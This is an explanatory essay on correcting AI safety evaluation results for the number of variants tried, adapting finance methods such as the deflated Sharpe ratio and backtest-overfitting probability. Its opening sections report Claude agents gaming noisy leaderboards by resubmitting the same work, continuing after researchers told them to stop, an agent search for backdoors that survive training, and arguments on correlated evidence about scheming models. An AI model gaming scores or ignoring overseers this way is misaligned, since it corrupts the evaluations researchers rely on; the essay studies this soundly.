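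The agents could submit predictions to the test as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set". In the extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one that scored best to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents continued but planned their submissions more carefully.

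We therefore can't infer from the score of 0.97 how well the method would work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on the new tasks of judging solutions to mathematics problems and to coding problems, and allowed themselves to adjust the settings. The best idea worked on both tasks, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They also tried a third idea, which had scored 0.78, in Anthropic's production system with Claude Sonnet 4. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found the right way to draw out the larger model's preferences, so the result is weak evidence against the idea, but the benefit at production scale remains unproven.

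How often agents re-score seems to depend on the task. The AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact studied three searches in which teams of four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, typically for about 16 hours. In one, the agents had to teach a model a set of made-up associations. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the logs showed that one agent had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row.

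In another search, the agents had to collect evidence for an essay, and language models graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions the essay had hardly changed. All the agents ended up resubmitting the same text to get a better grade from the noisy judges, and they kept returning to this even after the researchers told them to do real research. A second run with a different Claude model went much the same way. Almost any rise in the best score while the agents were resubmitting the same text would have been illusory.

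The remaining search went best, apparently because the agents' methods reached the maximum score almost at once. The agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. With nothing left to gain on the leaderboard, they designed harder tests of their own and used those to find backdoors that lasted. They did the same when the researchers repeated the run.

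Three tasks are too few to establish how common any of this is, and the researchers relied partly on asking the agents what they were trying to do. But the pattern makes sense, because an agent that can still make real improvements gains more from trying a new idea than from having the same work scored again. Re-scoring becomes the easiest way to raise its score when real improvement is difficult and the judge is noisy. The low rate of re-scoring in the August study, under 2% of attempts, probably doesn't apply to research that is harder to grade.

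### When several tests share the same error

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that agreement between benchmarks, hidden benchmarks, audits and larger models can be much weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be. The paper is about a later stage, when AI agents will produce most of the evidence about whether their successors are safe to deploy. Even if each study is sound on its own, their uncertainties are correlated, so anyone who combines the studies as if they were independent will be overconfident.

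Ten papers might each suggest that a new model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they can all be wrong.

A hypothetical example shows how much a shared flaw in tests can matter. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model always passes each of ten tests, and a misaligned one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a misaligned model passes all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so a model that passes all ten has only about a 0.1% chance of being misaligned. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every misaligned model pass them all. A misaligned model then has about a 10% chance of passing all ten, and a model that does so has about a 9% chance of being misaligned. Ten more tests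 with the same possible flaw would barely lower that figure.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlation. Agents share training data and often the same underlying model, human reviewers share biases, and studies share assumptions and methods. They expect automation to make the problem worse, because agents are more alike than human researchers and can produce far more papers than anyone can check for hidden connections. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how strong the correlations are.

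In one of the two Anthropic studies, Wen and colleagues found that agents working on mathematics problems had exploited the fact that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. The researchers had prepared a second test with problems from a different source to catch methods that fitted only the original data. This method also worked on the second test because its most common answers were often right too, so it appeared to have passed an independent check.

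In the August study, Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks to test the same mechanism as the selection set. For deception, they tested lying under pressure and excluded cases where someone instructs the model to lie. They wrote the instructions for the Petri audits to target the same mechanism. This is a fair way to test whether a fix works in new settings, but none of the tests would detect a failure outside the chosen definition. Versions of Claude also proposed the methods, approved the code, acted as the auditor and judged the conversations. If Claude tends to mistake a certain kind of evasive answer for an honest one, agents could find methods that encourage such answers, and Claude would approve those methods when judging the audits.

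All ten searches succeeded, which is hard to attribute to luck because they mostly used different items and several different models, so chance errors in one had little to do with those in another. But the successes aren't ten independent confirmations that the benchmarks predict how models behave in real use. Chen and colleagues describe all their evaluations as proxies for that behaviour, and they didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

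In most sciences, researchers discover a mistake shared by several studies when work that builds on the result fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because the first test that doesn't share the mistake may be the deployment of a misaligned model.

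## Adjusting the winning result for the number of attempts

A team that knows how many variants it tried can check whether luck alone would explain the winning score. The check usually starts from a p-value, the probability that a variant with no real effect would score at least this well. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If a team tests 150 useless variants, seven or eight will meet that standard on average. Finance researchers correct for this by raising either the p-values or the performance a strategy has to beat.

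### Three ways to raise a p-value

Harvey and Liu compare three adjustments on six hypothetical trading strategies. Five of the six would be significant if each were the only strategy tested.

| Strategy | Single-test p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 3 | 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
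| 4 | 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Significant at 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, here six. It limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests. The chance of at least one error in six tests can't exceed the sum of the chances of an error in each test, so the method works even when the tests are correlated.

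Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, the next by four and so on. If the first discovery is real, at most five useless strategies remain, so correcting for five tests is enough. If it is false, further errors don't raise the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false discovery. An adjusted value also can't be lower than the one before it, so strategy 4 gets strategy 3's value of 0.0512 instead of 3 × 0.0135 = 0.0405.

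This last rule can give different results the same adjusted p-value. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models and applies Holm's method to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not significant, and all three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli method (BHY) limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared discoveries that are false. It starts from the largest p-value and works down. It multiplies the p-value in position *i*, counting from the smallest, by 6 × 2.45 / *i*, where 2.45 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/6. If the result is higher than the adjusted value just below it in the table, the strategy takes that lower value instead. Strategy 4 gets 0.0135 × 14.7 / 4 = 0.0496. The formula gives strategies 1 to 3 higher values, so they also take 0.0496.

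Harvey and Liu leave the largest p-value unadjusted. The standard version multiplies it by 2.45 as well, which would give 0.13 and 0.15 for the last two strategies. The same four strategies pass either way, but the two versions can give different results. If all six p-values were 0.04, all six strategies would be significant under Harvey and Liu's version and none under the standard version.

BHY is harsher than Bonferroni when only one test passes, despite its reputation for leniency. By itself, strategy 1 would have an adjusted p-value of 0.005 × 14.7 = 0.0735, and it passes only because three others did nearly as well. With 150 variants, the sum that replaces 2.45 is about 5.6, so BHY is more lenient than Bonferroni only if at least six variants pass. The original Benjamini–Hochberg method omits this factor. Harvey and Liu note that it works when the tests are independent or positively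 dependent, which is often a reasonable assumption for variants scored on the same items.

### When each error rate is appropriate

Harvey and Liu think the family-wise error rate suits a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic, but they recommend BHY for finance because they think asset managers can accept more false discoveries as the number of tests grows. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) takes the opposite view, because people who generate strategies tend to rely on the single best one. An investor who spreads money over forty strategies can absorb the losses from two bad ones, but one who puts everything into the winner has no other strategies to offset the loss if it turns out to be bad.

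In safety research, a team that will deploy one variant, or publish a claim about it, should control the family-wise error rate. A team that wants a shortlist for further testing can control the false discovery rate instead. If it selects 20 variants at a rate of 5%, about one will be useless on average, and the team will probably find it in the next round of tests. The 5% is an average over the whole list, and variants near the bottom are more likely to be useless than those at the top. If none of the 150 variants works, the two error rates are equal, because any discovery is then false.

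*ProactBench* (2026) applied both kinds of correction to 36 correlations between benchmark scores from 16 language models. Under Holm's method, none of the correlations between existing benchmarks and Recovery, one of the paper's own measures, remained significant, so the paper treats them cautiously.

Correcting for multiple tests can be dangerous when a team is looking for harm. Suppose it checks whether its winner has made any of 20 other behaviours worse, each with a known pass rate of 80% on 200 items. In a single test, a fall of 4.7 points is significant. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the fall has to reach 7.9 points, so the team would miss more real damage. If a false alarm only means repeating a test, it is usually better to leave these checks uncorrected and repeat any that show a significant fall.

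### The Sharpe ratio haircut

An adjusted p-value is hard to compare with a return or a pass rate, so Harvey and Liu convert it back into a Sharpe ratio. They call the percentage drop from the original Sharpe ratio to the adjusted one the "haircut".

Their example is the strategy described earlier, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns, a *t* of about 3.35 and a single-test p-value of 0.0008. If it is the best of 200 independent strategies, the chance that luck would produce at least one result this good is:

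adjusted p = 1 − (1 − p)^*N* = 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15

In a single test, a p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a *t* of about 1.44. Dividing this *t* by √20 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.32, so the haircut is almost 60%.

Investors often apply a flat 50% discount to backtested Sharpe ratios. Harvey and Liu argue that this is a serious mistake, because the right discount depends on how strong the evidence is. They show this with three well-known strategies. One buys shares that are cheap relative to earnings, another buys recent winners (momentum), and the third buys shares that move less than the market (betting against beta). Each also bets against the opposite kind of share.

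| Strategy | Annual Sharpe ratio | *t* | Haircut, 10 tests | Haircut, 50 tests | Haircut, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap relative to earnings | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Momentum | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Betting against beta | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Correcting for 50 tests makes a small p-value about 50 times larger. This lowers *t* only slightly for strong results, because each equal increase in *t* shrinks the p-value by a larger factor than the last. The *t* of 7.29 falls only to 6.64, while the *t* of 2.99 falls to about 1.5, which halves the Sharpe ratio. A slightly weaker result would lose almost all of its Sharpe ratio.

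The haircut depends on the *t*-statistic, which combines the Sharpe ratio with the length of the record. Betting against beta has nearly the same Sharpe ratio as the twenty-year strategy in the first example, but its *t*-statistic is more than twice as high because its record is more than four times as long. Its haircut is 9% after 100 tests, while the twenty-year strategy's is almost 60% after 200. The larger number of tests explains only a small part of that difference. In a safety evaluation, the number of items plays the same role as the length of the record.

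### The haircut for a pass rate

Suppose the winner in the running example passes 176 of the 200 items, or 88%. It leads the 80% baseline by 8 points, which is 2.83 standard errors of 2.83 points each. (The two figures match by coincidence.) A useless variant would do at least this well with a probability of about 0.0023. This one-sided p-value counts only improvements. Harvey and Liu use two-sided values because an investor can profit from a reliably bad strategy by betting against it, but a safety team has no such option.

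For the best of 150 independent variants, the adjusted p-value is 1 − (1 − 0.0023)¹⁵⁰, or about 0.30. A team testing 150 useless variants would see a winner at least this good in roughly three searches out of ten. The Bonferroni correction gives a slightly higher figure, 0.35. A single variant would have a p-value of 0.30 if it led by about 0.54 standard errors, or 1.5 points, so the haircut reduces the winner's score from 88% to 81.5%.

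These figures rely on a normal approximation and on the assumption that the team knows the baseline exactly. The approximation is adequate here because an exact binomial calculation leads to the same conclusion, with a single-test p-value of 0.0020 and an adjusted p-value of 0.26.

Harvey and Liu also calculate the lowest return that would be significant. For a strategy with 240 months of data and an annual volatility of 10%, the hurdle is 0.37% a month in a single test. After 300 tests, it rises to 0.62% with BHY and 0.70% with Bonferroni. A safety team can work out the equivalent before it starts a search. With a known baseline of 80% and a Bonferroni correction, the winner needs at least these scores:

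| Variants tried | 100 items | 200 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% | 84.7% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 90.3% | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| 150 | 93.6% | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 1,500 | 96.0% | 91.3% | 85.6% |

The corrections can also hide real progress. A variant with a true pass rate of 85% is a clear improvement, but on 200 items it has only about a 3% chance of reaching the hurdle for 150 variants. On 800 items, the chance is slightly over 50%. A team that expects gains of a few points should therefore enlarge the test before starting, because no later correction can recover the missing information.

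### From the probabilistic to the deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado raises the threshold a result must exceed, rather than lowering the result as the haircut does. It builds on the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which estimates how confident an investor can be that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds a chosen benchmark.

The derivation starts with the uncertainty in a Sharpe ratio. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, traces it through two results from 2002. Andrew Lo showed that, when returns are normal, the estimated ratio has a variance of about (1 + SR²/2) / *T*, where *T* is the number of returns. Elmar Mertens extended this to returns that aren't normal:

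variance ≈ [1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)SR²] / *T*

- γ₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when rare large losses interrupt many small gains.
- γ₄ is their kurtosis, which is higher when extreme returns are more common. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and the formula then reduces to Lo's.

The probabilistic Sharpe ratio divides the strategy's lead over the benchmark SR* by the square root of this variance, with *T* − 1 in place of *T*, and converts the answer into a probability:

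PSR(SR*) = Φ( (SR − SR*) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)SR²) )

Negative skewness increases the uncertainty because a short record may contain no disaster, which makes the strategy look more profitable and steadier than it is. López de Prado gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If its returns were normally distributed, the probability that its true ratio is above zero would be 0.982. With the fund's actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2, the probability is 0.913. A third year of similar returns would raise it to 0.953.

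The benchmark for the deflated Sharpe ratio is the highest Sharpe ratio expected from *N* useless strategies. It comes from the expected-maximum formula used earlier for the 150 variants, with the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials in place of the standard error.

In an example from López de Prado (2015), *Advances in Quantitative Meta-Strategies*, an analyst tries 100 independent strategies on five years of daily returns. The best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The estimated probability that its true Sharpe ratio exceeds zero is above 0.9999. But the best of 100 strategies would be expected to reach a ratio of about 1.8 by luck alone, and the probability that the true ratio exceeds 1.8 is only 0.90, so López de Prado rejects the strategy at the 95% level. It would have passed if the analyst had tried only 46 strategies,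 or if the returns had been normally distributed and the analyst had tried no more than 88.

The method can also expose a winner that is pure noise. *Online tools for demonstration of backtest overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) applies it to a program like the one described earlier, which searches random prices for a profitable trading rule. In the paper's example, the program tries about 20,000 combinations of settings. The sample output shows a winning rule with a deflated Sharpe ratio of only 0.37 that loses money on new data.

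### The deflated probability for a pass rate

In the running example, the expected best score from luck is 87.6%. The winner's 88% is only 0.16 standard errors above that bar, which gives a deflated probability of Φ(0.16), or about 0.56. The table compares both methods for the best of 150 independent variants:

| Winning score | Single-test p-value | Adjusted p-value | Score after haircut | Deflated probability |
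|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.017 | 0.92 | below 80% | 0.29 |
| 88% | 0.0023 | 0.30 | 81.5% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 85.3% | 0.81 |
| 92% | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 88.3% | 0.94 |
| 94% | 0.0000004 | 0.00006 | 90.9% | 0.99 |

A winning score of 90% is significant after the p-value adjustment, but its deflated probability is well below 0.95. Reaching 0.95 would take a score of about 92.2%. A search over 150 useless variants would produce a winner with that score or higher only about once in 800 times, so the deflated method is far stricter than an ordinary 5% test.

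The two methods differ because the deflated calculation assumes the winning score is as uncertain as a single score. With 150 variants, the best score from luck alone varies much less, and is nearly always between two and four standard errors above the true rate. A cut-off of 0.95 is therefore much stricter than a test with a 5% error rate, and will reject more variants that work.

The deflated probability is also easy to misread. A value of 0.56 does not mean that an 88% winner has a 56% chance of being a real improvement, even though López de Prado describes the measure as the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero. To work out that chance, the team would also need to know how often its ideas work, which neither method takes into account. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list the same confusion about p-values among five common mistakes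 in judging investments, and propose Bayesian methods that include the share of strategies that work.

Safety teams should calculate the deflated probability from pass rates, as above, and not put pass/fail results into the Sharpe ratio formula. A lucky score raises the average and lowers the measured standard deviation, and both changes increase the Sharpe ratio. At 88%, the winner's results have a standard deviation of 0.325, a skewness of −2.3 and a kurtosis of 6.5. If the threshold is the best ratio expected from normally distributed noise, the full formula gives a deflated probability of 0.73, compared with 0.56 from pass rates. Without the skewness and kurtosis terms, it would give 0.79.

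Those terms aren't needed when a team works with pass rates, because the pass rate already determines the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. Using the standard error at 88% instead of 80% only changes the answer from 0.56 to about 0.58. The shape of the distribution could matter more for graded scores, such as Petri's ratings from 1 to 10, if a few terrible conversations account for most of the variation.

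### When the baseline is uncertain

A team rarely knows its baseline exactly. If it measured the 80% by testing the original model once on 200 other items, the baseline has its own standard error of 2.83 points. If the baseline score is low by chance, every variant looks better. Accounting for this error raises the adjusted p-value of the 88% winner from 0.30 to about 0.43.

Testing the baseline on the same items as the variants usually helps, because the team can count the items on which the two models differ. Suppose the winner passes 24 items that the baseline failed and fails 8 that the baseline passed. The net gain is 16 items, and its standard error is roughly the square root of 32, the number of items that changed. The lead is 16/√32, or 2.83 standard errors, the same as before. If the winner had gained 18 items and lost 2, the lead would be 16/√20, or 3.6 standard errors, and the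 adjusted p-value would fall to about 0.03.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that paired comparisons like this were designed for two models, and that running them on every pair creates a multiple-testing problem of its own. A team with 150 variants needs to correct for 150 comparisons if it only tests whether each one beats the baseline, but for all 11,175 pairs if it wants to rank the variants.

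### When variants share their errors

The adjusted p-value of 0.30 assumes independent errors, so the correction is too strict for variants that share errors. Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, adapts the Bonferroni test to strategies where every pair has the same correlation ρ. His test gives most weight to the winner's lead over the average strategy, because luck shared by all the strategies cancels out of that lead.

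With a correlation of 0.5 and an average score of 80% across the 150 variants, the 88% winner is 4.0 standard errors ahead by Pav's formula, and the Bonferroni p-value falls from 0.35 to 0.005. If the variants averaged 82%, the p-value would be about 0.15. The higher average weakens the evidence for the winner because the test assumes that it reflects easier items. The average could also be higher because most of the variants are slightly better than the baseline. Testing the baseline on the same items would help to tell these explanations apart.

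Pav warns that the other strategies' results can distort this test. One disastrous strategy pulls down the average and makes the winner look better. The same thing could happen in safety testing if a few training runs crashed and left models that failed every item. A safety team should therefore decide how to treat such runs before it looks at the winner.

### When the spread includes real differences

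The deflated Sharpe ratio uses the spread of results across all the trials to estimate the effect of luck. That spread also includes real differences between strategies, so the threshold for the winning result can be too high.

In the earlier example where the variants' true pass rates had a standard deviation of 4 points, the formula gives a threshold of 93%. The typical winner also scores about 93%, so its deflated probability is only about 0.5. But its true rate, estimated by shrinkage, is about 88.7%, with an uncertainty of 2.3 points, so it is almost certainly better than the 80% baseline. The deflated probability is low because the formula counts the team's success in finding good variants as luck.

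One solution is to calculate the threshold for the winning result from noise alone. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) does this for a different reason, which is that most of its 545 recorded trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. With only 139 days of test data, the best of 545 trials would be expected to reach a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26 by luck, or about 4 when annualized. None of the strategies tested came close. A search this large on so little data can hardly confirm even a good strategy.

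The noise-only bar is too high if the variants share errors. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the expected best score from luck is only 85.3%, which gives the 88% winner a deflated probability of about 0.83. The observed spread of the variants' scores would reflect this correlation, but the ordinary standard error would not. The safest approach is to use item-by-item results to estimate only the noise that differs between variants.

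Extreme trials can also distort the observed spread. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes both the number of trials and their spread from an automatic log of the search, but excludes strategies that were planted as demonstrations, because their abnormal Sharpe ratios would have raised the threshold for the honest strategies. Choosing the right number of trials is a larger problem, which a later section covers.

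### When scores are close to 100%

The normal approximation fails when a test has almost no room for improvement. If the baseline passes 98% of 200 items, the standard error is about 1 point, and the formula puts the threshold for 150 variants at 100.6%, which no variant can reach. Yet each useless variant has a 1.8% chance of passing every item, so at least one of the 150 would get a perfect score in about 93% of searches.

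The Sharpe ratio also breaks down when a model passes every item. The standard deviation is then zero, so the ratio is infinite and the usual error bar around the score has no width. *evalci* avoids the zero-width error bar by using Wilson intervals. For 200 passes out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 98.1% to 100%.

Exact binomial probabilities are easy to calculate and work at any pass rate. They also show when a test is too easy to be useful. With 150 variants and 200 items, even a perfect score isn't significant if the baseline's true pass rate is above about 96%. A team in that position needs harder items or many more of them.

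### A significant winner and its true gain

A significant result can still have a badly inflated score. If the baseline pass rate is 80%, a variant with a true pass rate of 85% needs to score about 90% on 200 items to be significant after adjusting for 150 attempts. Whenever it reaches significance, its measured gain is therefore about twice its real gain.

The same distinction applies to Chen and colleagues' winner on sycophancy, which closed 26% of the gap. Under the simple assumptions used earlier to estimate the effect of luck in that study, its lead is more than six standard errors, so it would remain highly significant after the adjustment. The haircut would reduce the 26% only to about 23%, even though luck could account for a substantial part of the gain. Harvey and Liu define their haircut ratio as the result that would be equally convincing from a single test, not as an estimate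 of the true performance.

In *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, Pav (2026) simulated strategies with known true Sharpe ratios, picked the one with the best backtest, and compared several estimates of its true ratio with the actual value. Subtracting the expected maximum worked well when all the strategies were equally good, but it often corrected too much when their true ratios varied. The James–Stein estimator, a form of the shrinkage described earlier, was the most accurate when the true ratios followed a normal distribution. A more complicated method did better when only a few strategies were good and the rest were bad.

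Pav also asked which estimate would best rank the winners of different searches, as an investor might want to do when one analyst has tried ten strategies and another has tried 2,000. Across 60,000 simulations with independent returns, he measured the rank correlation between each estimate and the winner's true Sharpe ratio, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

| Estimate of the winner's performance | Rank correlation with the truth |
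|---|---|
| Uncorrected best result | 0.21 |
| Best result minus the expected maximum | 0.62 |
| James–Stein shrinkage | 0.76 |

The uncorrected results were a poor guide partly because they favoured larger searches. Comparing the headline scores of two safety papers has the same problem.

Shrinkage lost its advantage when the strategies were highly correlated. When correlations between strategies were 0.75 to 0.9, the uncorrected result had a rank correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for James–Stein. Unlike Hu and Tang, Pav had not adjusted the formula for shared noise.

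To apply shrinkage, a reader needs only the winning score, the number of items, the number of variants, the average and variance of the variants' scores, and an estimate of how much noise those scores share. A safety paper could report all of these in one sentence.

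## Estimating how often the selection procedure picks a poor variant

The haircut and the deflated Sharpe ratio are both used to assess the winner's score. To test the procedure that picked the winner, a team can repeatedly split the test in half, choose the best variant on one half, and check how it ranks on the other. If the chosen variant often ranks below the median there, the procedure is no better than choosing at random.

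In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey and colleagues define the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the chance that the candidate with the best result on one half of the data ranks below the median on the other half. They estimate it with combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV), which repeats this comparison for every way of dividing blocks of the data into two equal halves.

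The method uses only ranks on each half, so it needs no formula for the noise and no estimate of how strongly the variants' errors are correlated. If one half contains easier items, every variant scores higher there and the ranking stays roughly the same.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Build a score matrix with one column for each variant and one row for each item. Every variant needs a score on every item.
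2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, *S*.
3. Form every split that puts half of the blocks on one side and half on the other.
4. In each split, find the variant with the best score on the first half. Then rank all *N* variants on the second half, from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best.
5. Divide the chosen variant's rank by *N* + 1 to get its relative rank, ω, and calculate the logit, λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)).
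6. Count the share of splits in which the logit is negative. This share is the estimated PBO.

The logit is negative when the chosen variant ranks below the median, zero at the median and positive above it. Only the sign affects the PBO, but the size is useful for plotting how consistent the results are across splits.

Four blocks can be split into a choosing half and a testing half in six ways, and 16 blocks in 12,870 ways (the paper misprints this as 12,780). Each half is used once for choosing and once for testing, so if the winner's score falls on average across all the splits, the cause can't be that the testing halves are harder.

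Suppose a team has three variants and a 200-item test made up of four scenario families, with 50 items in each. The variants pass these numbers of items:

| Variant | Family A | Family B | Family C | Family D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45 | 45 | 35 | 35 | 160 |
| Y | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 164 |
| Z | 35 | 35 | 44 | 44 | 158 |

With each family as a block, the six splits give these results:

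| Families used to choose | Winner | Passes on those families | Passes on the other two | Rank on the other two | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | X | 90 | 70 | Last | −1.10 |
| C and D | Z | 88 | 70 | Last | −1.10 |
| A and C | Y | 82 | 82 | First | 1.10 |
| A and D | Y | 82 | 82 | First | 1.10 |
| B and C | Y | 82 | 82 | First | 1.10 |
| B and D | Y | 82 | 82 | First | 1.10 |

In two of the six splits, the variant that wins on one half comes last on the other, so the PBO is one third. This measures how often the procedure picks a poor variant, not the probability that Y is a bad choice. Using all 200 items, the team would choose Y, which came first on both halves in every split where it was selected. But if the team had written only families A and B, it would have chosen X, the worst of the three on C and D.

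### Why the blocks should be scenario families

If the team instead put an equal share of every family into each block, X would pass 80 items in any half, Y 82 and Z about 79. Y would win every split, so the PBO would be zero. Assigning items to blocks at random would add some noise to these figures but would still hide that X and Z are each good at only two kinds of scenario.

Random blocks are also a problem when a test contains near-copies of the same scenario, because the copies end up on both sides of the split. A variant that happens to handle that scenario well then scores higher on both halves, so the halves agree more than two separately written tests would.

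Bailey and colleagues keep related observations together for a similar reason. They cut a price history into continuous blocks so that patterns within a month or a quarter survive. They consider 16 blocks reasonable in most cases, which with four years of daily data makes each block about a quarter of a year long.

A team can also use whole benchmarks as blocks to test whether a choice carries over from one benchmark to another. In Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark jailbreak searches, the gains barely carried over to other benchmarks, and splitting the items of one benchmark could not have revealed this. Benchmarks of different sizes should count equally, and a team can ensure this by averaging their pass rates.

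Few safety searches have many families or benchmarks, which makes the estimate coarse. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks in each main search, so at most four could serve as blocks. Four blocks give only six splits, so the PBO can only be a multiple of one sixth.

The estimate is also coarse when there are few variants. With three variants, the only possible relative ranks are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Pass/fail items also create many ties, since scores on 100 items can only be whole numbers. The *pbo* function in fynance, a finance software library, gives tied variants the average of their ranks. A team should choose its rules for ties and for winners exactly at the median before it runs the calculation.

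### How the estimate behaved in simulations

Bailey and colleagues tested CSCV on artificial strategies. All but one had an annual Sharpe ratio of exactly zero, and they varied the ratio of the remaining one:

| Sharpe ratio of the remaining strategy | PBO, 100 strategies over 1,000 days | PBO, 200 strategies over 1,000 days | PBO, 100 strategies over 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
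| 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.04 |

The estimate rises as useless strategies are added and falls as data is added, as it should, because it depends on how likely a useless strategy is to beat the one good strategy by luck.

The values close to 1 are misleading, though, because Bailey and colleagues adjusted each useless strategy's returns so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole record was exactly zero. A strategy that did well in one half therefore had to do badly in the other. Forcing every safety variant to pass exactly 160 of the 200 items would have the same effect. A variant that passed 86 of the first 100 could then pass only 74 of the rest, so the winner on one half would rank near last on the other.

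Real scores have no such constraint. If 150 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, a lucky score on one half doesn't predict the score on the other half. The winner is then equally likely to take any rank on the other half, and the PBO averages about 50%. A PBO near 50% is therefore a sign that the selection is no better than picking at random, even though it is far below 100%.

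In a more realistic example from the same paper, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the PBO was 55%. They then generated new prices with a real monthly pattern, in which returns were slightly higher on the first five trading days. The best version's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, too small an increase to do much to distinguish the two searches, but the PBO fell to 13%.

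To check the accuracy of CSCV, Bailey and colleagues simulated 1,000 score matrices for each of many combinations of settings. They compared the average CSCV estimate for each combination with a PBO calculated from extreme value theory. The average error was 2.1 percentage points, and the largest was 9.9, where CSCV gave 24.7% and the theory gave 14.8%. Nearly all the errors were cautious, meaning that CSCV overestimated PBO. A more direct simulation, which split each new matrix once and counted how often the winner fell below the median, agreed with the theory to within 4.2 points.

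I find the agreement among the three calculations less reassuring than it looks, because they all used strategies with fixed whole-record Sharpe ratios. Comparing them therefore can't detect any distortion from that constraint. The comparison also averages over 1,000 matrices, but a team has only one, so its own estimate may be less accurate than the average.

### How precise a single estimate is

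Bailey and colleagues calculated that 12,870 splits put the estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence. That would be right if the splits were independent, but they all rearrange the same 16 blocks. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, criticise the method for this overlap, which affects its standard errors and any significance tests based on them. In the worked example, the six splits are three pairs, each with the two halves swapped. Extra splits avoid an arbitrary choice of one division but don't add any items.

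Koshiyama and Firoozye also object that rearranging the blocks breaks the time order of the returns, despite the original paper's claim that the method preserves it. This matters less in safety testing because test items usually have no natural order.

Witzany (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting*, compared CSCV with other methods on 200 simple trading rules for the S&P 500 share index. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 over four years. Depending on the method, the estimated PBO varied widely:

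| Method | PBO |
|---|---|
| CSCV | 0.32 |
| Resampling the price history | 0.44 |
| Simpler Bayesian model | 0.17 |
| Bayesian model that allows for useless rules | 0.40 |

Witzany then altered the returns to test extreme cases. When he removed almost all the differences between the rules' average returns, CSCV gave a PBO of 1. He concludes that CSCV is biased against the winner when all the rules have average returns near zero. But over four years, returns this volatile would normally produce chance differences of about nine percentage points a year between useless rules, and he left differences of only about one point. As in the original tests, most of the effect comes from forcing the two halves to offset each other.

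In the other case, Witzany raised the best rule's return until its Sharpe ratio was 2.27, far above the rest. CSCV then gave a PBO of 0.01 and implied that the rule would lose only 2.7% of its Sharpe ratio. The two Bayesian models implied losses of 26% and 19%, so Witzany considers CSCV too optimistic when one strategy stands out.

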